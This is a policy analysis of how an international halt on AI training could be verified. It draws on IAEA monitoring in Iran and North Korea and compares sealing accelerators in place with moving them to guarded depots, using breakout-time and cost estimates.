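Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran dismantled about two thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and stored them at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. After the United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran put stored centrifuges back into service. It did not get the uranium back from Russia, but it could make more. By June 2025 it had about 9.9 tonnes of enriched uranium, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). That included 441 kilograms enriched up to 60 per cent, or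 roughly ten of the IAEA's significant quantities. Storing accelerators abroad would likewise hold back only the existing stock, while factories could go on making new chips.

The IAEA lost track of this uranium because its inspections stopped, which can happen without anyone breaking a seal. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew all its staff by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

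Inspectors regained some access under an agreement signed in Cairo in September, visiting almost all the undamaged sites in Tehran but none of the bombed ones (IAEA (2025)). On 20 November 2025 the agency's Board passed a resolution asking for detailed reports on the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day. In February 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored its most highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell what the vehicles were carrying. New American and Israeli attacks on 28 February stopped inspections again.

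The situation had barely improved by the end of 2026. In September the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In November the IAEA's head told the Board that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, also quotes four Western governments as saying that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of the highly enriched uranium for a year and a half, and that there was no technical obstacle to the inspectors' return.

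Iran's nuclear chief replied on 29 November that the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). But the IAEA's head had told its Board on the first day of the strikes that nuclear facilities must never be attacked.

Inspectors never made an opening count at Iran's new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Seventeen months later the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

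| Case | What the IAEA was monitoring | How its access ended | When the IAEA knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, December 2002 | Reactor, used fuel, fuel factory, reprocessing plant | Nine days' notice, then four days of cutting seals | At once | Inspectors out ten days after the first cuts; reports of a restart within ten weeks |
| Iran, January 2006 | Enrichment site | Notice, then removal in front of inspectors | Beforehand | Enriched uranium by April |
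| North Korea, September 2008 | Reprocessing plant, stored parts | The IAEA unsealed the plant on request | Beforehand, for the plant | North Korea barred inspectors from Yongbyon in October |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants, enriched uranium | Foreign attack, then a law suspending cooperation | At once | No check of the most sensitive uranium for about 18 months |

In all four cases the IAEA learned of the change promptly, but that did not restore control. These were open breaches, so they provide little evidence of how well seals catch a government that cheats in secret. A government that breaches openly also has to accept the political consequences, and North Korea tolerated the seals for eight years before it did so.

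### Four places to keep the accelerators

The site determines which government could seize the hardware and how quickly that government could use it. The table uses the earlier estimates for reaching 10^24 FLOP, in the pessimistic case where whoever seizes a depot already has a small hall with 3.6 megawatts of power and liquid cooling. The acceptance column is a judgement, since no government has negotiated over any of these arrangements for accelerators.

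| Arrangement | Time from seizure to 10^24 FLOP | Who would probably accept it | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed in place | 27 hours, or about three days if drained and uncabled | Owners and host governments | None, since the host already has the hardware |
| Depot in the same country | Just under six days | Host governments; rivals more readily than sealing | One order takes many owners' hardware |
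| Depot in a third country | Just under six days for the holder; longer for the owner's government | Governments with few accelerators | The holder keeps, sells or uses the hardware |
| Each rival holds the other's | Just under six days, using the other side's hardware | Rivals with similar stocks, reluctantly | Each side has a ready supply for its own breakout |

Moving the hardware to a depot at home gains three to five days against a government that is willing to act openly and has a hall ready, or about two months if it has no hall ready. Three to five days is too short for economic pressure to work. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disrupting a dangerous project among the ways to enforce their agreement, but only disruption could take effect within a week. Sanctions might still deter a government beforehand if it believed that other countries would impose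 them.

If the hardware is in a depot abroad, the owner's government would have to get it back before using it. The packed trays from a site with 100,000 Rubin GPUs would weigh about 875 tonnes, enough to fill nine cargo flights at 100 tonnes each. Nobody could arrange those flights without the holder's knowledge, and the holder could refuse to release the trays. Taking them by force would mean attacking another country, a much bigger step than cutting seals at home.

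The holder then becomes the government that might seize the hardware. It would have perhaps $12.5 billion of it on its territory, and the owner's rivals might offer it money or threaten it. The inspectorate should prefer a country without large liquid-cooled data halls, though many countries have or could build a hall for only 20 racks. Splitting the stock among five holders would reduce what any one could steal, but each would still have 278 racks' worth of trays, about 14 times what the quick run needs. Guards from several countries at the same depot would make a quiet seizure harder, but they would be no better placed than the inspectors at Yongbyon if the holder's army arrived.

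The governments that own the most accelerators have the least reason to store them abroad. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that even their own agreement, which lets hardware stay at home, would mean giving up the American lead in AI. Sending the chips abroad would be a much larger concession, and the owner would have to trust that the holder had not copied or altered anything. A country with a few thousand accelerators and no suitable depot might find storing them with a neighbour an attractive way to save money.

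Mutual holding sounds like the best deterrent, since each rival would have something to lose. Suppose country A sends accelerators with capacity a to country B, and B sends capacity b to A. If the halt collapses and each keeps what it holds, A's stock changes by:

b − a

If the two sides have sent each other equal amounts of computing capacity, neither gains any by keeping the other's accelerators. Whoever starts using them first does gain a lead of several days. If A has sent 400,000 H100-equivalents and B only 100,000, B gains 300,000 by ending the arrangement. The exchange would therefore have to be equal, and the side with more accelerators would need another arrangement for the rest.

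Hostages work as a deterrent when the holder can't use them and the owner badly wants them back. Accelerators are a poor choice because they are useful to whoever has them. Cryptographic keys would be better. If each accelerator would not run without a code from the other side, as in the lock that Buterin proposes, each rival could hold the codes for the other's accelerators without gaining any computing power. A government that left the halt on its own would then have useless machines until it defeated the lock. Existing accelerators don't have such locks, so this could not help in a halt that started soon.

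### Destroying a depot that a government has seized

If a government seized the hardware anyway, other governments might decide to destroy it. Depots would make this easier, which is one argument for them. Three buildings are easier to find and hit than 100 data centres, a storeroom contains almost no people, and bombing one releases no radioactive material. Knowing that others could destroy the stock might also discourage a government from seizing it.

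The same features make a depot attractive to an attacker even when nobody has broken the rules. A rival that wanted a permanent lead could destroy another country's accelerators in one night, then claim it had detected a breakout. A depot might also be hit in a war that had nothing to do with AI. Owners who feared an attack would disperse or bury their hardware, which would make inspection harder. Iran's nuclear chief says his country built underground sites because of the threat of attack.

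A strike would also have to destroy nearly all the trays to prevent small runs. If it destroyed 99 per cent of the trays from 1,389 racks, 14 racks' worth would survive, and after reinstallation they could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The same strike would hinder very large runs much more. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take the surviving trays almost four years, compared with about two weeks for the whole stock. Being able to bomb a depot is therefore much less useful to governments that fear small runs than to those worried only about the largest ones.

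Even after a successful strike, someone would have to establish what was left, which has proved difficult in Iran. The attacks there destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating in June 2025, but the IAEA has been unable to say where the uranium is. Inspectors looking for 14 racks' worth of trays would have to search a wrecked building controlled by a government that had just been bombed. If they found fewer trays than the register listed, they could not easily tell whether the rest had burned or been trucked away before the strike.

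Putting the depot in a third country would protect it from some of this, because a rival would have to attack a neutral state to reach the hardware. It would also make a justified strike harder, because the strike might hit a host country that had kept its promises but lost the depot to another government's troops.

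## Choosing between sealing and removal: a worked example

Most halts would presumably end without a seizure or an air strike. In those cases, the choice between sealing and removal would depend on how many inspectors were available, what each plan cost, and how soon owners needed their machines back.

### What inspections take at the IAEA

IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023 and covered more than 1,300 locations, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per location. The IAEA reports that it also checked 26,000 seals and maintained 1,376 cameras that year. Its totals have been fairly steady, with published 2024 figures close to those for 2023.

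| Year | Days in the field | Verifications | Seals checked | Cameras | Safeguards budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14,649 | 3,042 | 27,900 | 1,378 | €147 million, plus €23 million in extra contributions |
| 2022 | 14,066 | 2,975 | 25,600 | 1,414 | €152 million, plus €26 million |
| 2023 | 14,302 | 3,136 | 26,000 | 1,376 | – |

By the IAEA's figures, its regular budget worked out at about €10,800 for each day in the field in 2022 and about €10,000 in 2021. That is far more than an inspector's pay and travel would cost, because the budget also covers analysts, laboratories and equipment.

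IAEA Bulletin's *Safeguards* (2022) says that about 275 of the 870 staff in the agency's safeguards department regularly go out on inspections. Each averages about 52 field days a year. Teams usually have two to ten people. They need around half an hour to get through security, then meet the operator and review the accounts, which leaves four to six hours to inspect the plant. At five useful hours a day, the 93 hours needed to check every rack seal at the 100,000-accelerator site would take 19 inspector-days rather than 12.

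Inspecting an idle data hall could take less effort than inspecting a nuclear plant of similar value, because inspectors don't have to wear radiation badges or send samples to a laboratory, and nothing in the hall should change between visits. It could also take much more, because an owner can restart the hall in a day. The IAEA concentrates its effort on the quickest routes to a weapon, and its "near term" category covers any route that takes two years or less. Every arrangement for idle accelerators would fall into that category.

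Inspectors also take a long time to train. The IAEA's introductory course lasts six months, and 11 new inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes a growing workload and strained budgets, so an AI inspectorate could not expect to borrow many inspectors from the agency.

### One region and its assumptions

A hypothetical region has one campus with 100,000 Rubin GPUs in four halls, and 100 small sites with 200 GPUs each. Each small site has 50 compute trays in three racks, together worth up to $25 million, and would need about two weeks to reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

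A trusted host government would answer an alarm itself, by sending police or cutting the power, so inspectors mainly have to guard against owners and thieves. With a distrusted government, inspectors also have to consider that the government itself might be cheating. All the values below are assumptions, though some are based on figures given earlier.

| Item | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Inspector-day, including overheads | $12,000, close to the IAEA's average |
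| Technician's time | $100 an hour |
| Guards | $6,000 a month each, five to a post |
| Guard posts | Four at the campus, one at each small site, ten at the depot |
| Depot building | $100,000 a month |
| Packing and trucks | $200 a tray; $10,000 for each guarded trip |
| Damage in handling | One tray in 200 each way, $50,000 to repair |
| Inspections, trusted host | Campus, 20 inspector-days a month; small sites, two inspectors for a day each quarter; depot, 10 inspector-days a month |
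| Inspections, distrusted host | Campus, one inspector at all hours (90 shifts a month); small sites, two inspectors for a day each month; depot, 35 inspector-days a month |

The depot needs fewer inspectors than the campus. Nobody can run the accelerators there, so a team has time to fly in after an alarm. Its 35 inspector-days would cover a weekly visit by two people and a monthly test of 1,000 trays.

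This example leaves out monitoring equipment because it is cheap by comparison. The IAEA's roughly 55,600 registered items cost it over €259 million, or about €4,700 each. At that price, five devices at each small site would cost about €2.3 million in total. The agency has also designed a wireless version of the electronic seal that is replacing the EOSS, and this version might suit small server rooms.

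### Four plans

Governments could seal all the accelerators in place, move them all to one depot, or seal those at the campus and move only those at the small sites. They could also seal them all in place and remove the power shelves. Where a cell in the table has two figures, the first is for a trusted host and the second for a distrusted one.

| Plan | Inspector-days to set up | Inspector-days a month | Moving cost, out and back | Monitoring cost a month | Extra restart delay | Largest loss from one breach |
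|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seal everything | 380 | 87 / 290 | – | $4.2m / $6.6m | None | One hall, 25,000 accelerators |
| Move everything | 856 | 10 / 35 | $36.5m | $0.5m / $0.8m | 45 days for the campus, 14 for small sites | One depot compartment, 4,000 accelerators |
| Seal the campus, move the small sites | 506 | 30 / 125 | $8.2m | $0.9m / $2.0m | 14 days, small sites only | One hall, 25,000 accelerators |
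| Seal everything, remove power shelves | 670 | 87 / 290 | $8m | $4.3m / $6.7m | 12 days | One hall, unusable until someone replaces the shelves |

Every plan starts with the same count, which takes 180 inspector-days at the campus and 200 at the small sites. Emptying the campus adds 350 inspector-days. At the small sites, staff would pack the trays themselves, and inspectors would test all 5,000 trays on arrival. The testing would take 21 days on ten test benches and add 126 inspector-days.

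Moving the campus out and back would cost about $28 million. The largest item is damage, at $12.5 million, followed by $5.6 million for technicians, $5 million for packing, $4.2 million for inspectors and $1 million for trucks. The small sites would cost $8.2 million.

The last column shows what is behind a single outer door. Moving everything looks safest by this measure only if the depot has 30 separately sealed compartments and a thief opens just one. A host government that seized the building would get all 120,000 accelerators.

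The number of inspectors may be a tighter limit than money. With a distrusted host, sealing everything would take about 3,860 inspector-days in the first year, or 27 per cent of the IAEA's worldwide total for 2023. The campus would need five resident inspectors. If the others spent 52 days a year in the field, as IAEA inspectors do, the region would need about 58 inspectors altogether. Training them at the IAEA's recent pace of 11 a year would take more than five years.

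Moving the small sites' accelerators to bonded storage would cut the requirement to about 23 inspectors, who would take about two years to train. A new inspectorate could run bigger courses and hire data-centre technicians, but it would have few experienced inspectors to teach the courses.

### The break-even rule

Removal costs money at the start and end of a halt and saves money every month in between. It pays when the halt lasts longer than:

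break-even length = round-trip cost ÷ (monthly cost of monitoring in place − monthly cost of monitoring in the depot)

Watching the accelerators in place at the 100 small sites costs $3.8 million a month with a trusted host and $5.4 million with a distrusted one, including $3 million for guards in either case. Moving the accelerators to bonded storage would pay for itself in 2.5 months with a trusted host and 1.8 months with a distrusted one.

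The campus is different because one set of inspectors and guards already covers 100,000 accelerators. Monitoring the campus costs $0.36 million a month with a trusted host and $1.2 million with a distrusted one. Even if the depot could take the campus trays at no extra monthly cost, the move would take about six and a half years to recover its cost with a trusted host, or about two years with a distrusted one.

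### The cost of restarting late

That rule leaves out the time owners lose while crews put the trays back. By the estimates given earlier, a depot adds 33 working days to the restart, or about 45 calendar days. If an accelerator earns $2 an hour, the loss at the campus is:

100,000 accelerators × $2 × 24 hours × 45 days = $216 million

The $2 an hour is an assumption, and the purchase price gives a rough check on it. Scher and colleagues use a 2025 price of about $31,250 for an H100, which is 89 cents an hour over four years of continuous use. A Rubin GPU does the work of about four H100s, so at the same price per unit of computing it would cost $3.57 an hour. Newer chips tend to cost less per unit, so $2 is plausible for a Rubin before electricity, which would add about 20 cents an hour at eight cents per kilowatt-hour.

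The $216 million is nearer an upper limit than a best guess, because owners could use the first racks while crews were still installing the last ones. If racks returned at a steady rate, the loss might be about half as large. But prices could jump at the end of a halt, when many customers would want computing capacity at once, and that would increase the loss.

Adding the delay to the round-trip cost changes the rule to:

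break-even length = (round-trip cost + value of lost time) ÷ monthly saving

For the campus, the break-even length becomes about 17 years with a distrusted host, or 9.5 years if the loss is half as large. With a trusted host it is more than 50 years, and the accelerators would be scrap long before then. For the small sites, a delay of 14 days costs $13.4 million, and the break-even length rises to 6.6 months with a trusted host and 4.7 months with a distrusted one.

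The inspectorate and the owners would disagree about which of these rules to use, because they bear different costs. Under the draft agreement, the governments on the Executive Council fund the inspectorate, while the owner bears the cost of the delay unless someone compensates it. An inspectorate that considered only its own budget might empty a distrusted host's campus for any halt longer than two years, without counting the $216 million. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could consolidate chips by using its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires compensation. If the compensation covered lost time, the same governments would face both costs.

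### Three lengths of halt

The next table totals the costs of moving, monitoring and delay, in millions of dollars. It leaves out the opening count, which costs about $4.6 million under every plan. The figures are again for a trusted and a distrusted host.

| Plan | Three months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal everything | 12 / 20 | 50 / 79 | 100 / 158 |
| Move everything | 267 / 268 | 272 / 276 | 278 / 286 |
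| Seal the campus, move the small sites | 24 / 28 | 32 / 46 | 43 / 70 |
| Seal everything, remove power shelves | 90 / 97 | 128 / 158 | 179 / 238 |

Sealing everything is the cheapest plan for a three-month halt. Moving the campus's accelerators would make no sense in a halt that short, because crews would need 35 working days to empty the campus and 37 to refill it, more than three months in total. For a halt of a year or longer, the cheapest plan is to seal the campus and move the accelerators from the small sites.

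Governments would rarely know in advance how long a halt would last. If they moved the accelerators out of the small sites and the halt ended after three months, they would have spent $8 million to $12 million more than necessary. If they sealed the accelerators in place and the halt lasted two years, they would have overspent by $57 million to $88 million. They should therefore move the accelerators early unless they are fairly confident that the halt will be short.

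### Assumptions that change the ranking

The case for moving accelerators out of the small sites depends heavily on the assumptions about guards. The table shows the break-even length for those sites, including the cost of delay, when one assumption is changed at a time.

| Change | Trusted host | Distrusted host |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 5 months |
| Inspector-day costs $2,000 instead of $12,000 | 8 months | 7 months |
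| An accelerator earns $4 an hour instead of $2 | 11 months | 8 months |
| Damaged trays need replacing at $500,000 each | 13 months | 10 months |
| Small sites need no extra guards | 76 months | 14 months |

If the small sites already had adequate security, sealing everything would be cheapest for a one-year halt with either host, and for a two-year halt with a trusted host. An inspectorate should check the locks and guards at the small sites before ordering them emptied. The price of an inspector-day matters little as long as guards make up most of the cost.

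The ranking for the campus is much more stable, except that it could change if the owner were able to rent out the emptied halls. To justify moving the accelerators in a two-year halt with a distrusted host, the halls would have to earn about $9 million a month after expenses, or $36 for each kilowatt of the site's power supply. In a one-year halt, they would have to earn about $19 million a month. Such rents might be realistic in ordinary times, but the obvious tenants for a liquid-cooled hall are AI companies, which would be under the same halt. A tenant might also still occupy the halls when the trays came back.

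Very long halts are another exception. If the chips were so old that nobody minded when they restarted, delay would cost nothing, and moving them off the campus would pay for itself after two years if the host were distrusted. Destroying them would probably be cheaper still.

### What extra warning costs

If the host is distrusted, the choice depends on both cost and how much warning each plan allows before a forbidden run finishes. By the earlier estimates, a cheating host would need about one day to reach 10^24 FLOP at a sealed campus, about three days if the campus was also drained and uncabled, and just under six days if the accelerators were in a depot and a small hall was ready elsewhere.

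Draining and uncabling would delay the owner's restart by about 15 days, which would cost $72 million, and the work itself would cost $2 million. The total comes to $37 million for each extra day of warning. Moving the campus would cost $244 million but save $29 million on monitoring over two years, for a net cost of about $43 million for each extra day.

The price per day is similar, so the choice depends on how quickly other governments could act. If they could stop a breakout within two days, a drained hall would give them enough time and a depot would be a waste of money. If they needed four or five days, only a depot would give them enough time. If they followed the draft agreement's six-day inspection procedure, neither would be enough, and the money would be better spent on a faster response. Inspectors at the campus could cut the response time, unless the host expelled them, as North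 Korea did.

Removing the power shelves costs about $77 million, including the delay. It would give several days of warning if a government had to order new shelves, but almost none if it had hidden 120 of them.

Moving the hardware to a depot also exposes it to risks on the road. The IAEA lists the ability to track transport casks securely, without an inspector present, among the capabilities for which it most needs outside support. An AI inspectorate might have to send an inspector with every truck until it had such a system.

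### Comparison with the draft agreement

The worked example mostly supports the rule proposed by Scher and colleagues, who would leave the largest sites in place and move the smallest. The campus has about 404,000 H100-equivalents, far above the 10,000 at which a site can stay in place. Each small site has about 810, and sites below 1,000 must move. In 8-bit arithmetic, however, a small site's capacity would more than double, putting it in the range where the draft has no firm rule.

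The case for moving chips out of small sites is also stronger in the draft than in the example. Chips relocated under the draft would keep running, so owners would lose little beyond the time spent moving. Moving idle chips to a depot delays their restart, so sealing small sites can be the better choice for a short halt.

The same figures show roughly how large a site has to be before sealing beats moving. Moving costs about $1,080 per accelerator, including the delay, and so grows with the size of the site. Watching a small site costs $38,000 or $54,000 a month whatever its size, because it needs one guard post and two visiting inspectors in any case. Once a depot is running, a site is therefore worth moving if:

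number of accelerators < monthly cost of watching the site × months ÷ $1,080

| Length of halt | Largest site worth moving, trusted host | Largest site worth moving, distrusted host |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 105 accelerators (430 H100-equivalents) | 150 (600) |
| One year | 420 (1,700) | 600 (2,400) |
| Two years | 840 (3,400) | 1,200 (4,800) |

For halts of one to two years, the dividing line between sealing and removal falls between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, the range the draft leaves open. The formula is rougher for the larger sites, which would probably need longer inspections and more than 14 extra days to restart. Longer inspections would favour removal, while a longer restart delay would favour sealing.

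The draft also lets the inspectorate order governments to consolidate their chips further if there are too many sites to monitor. That power would matter most in the first few years of a halt, when an inspectorate short of trained people might have to order chips moved out of sites that would be cheaper to seal.
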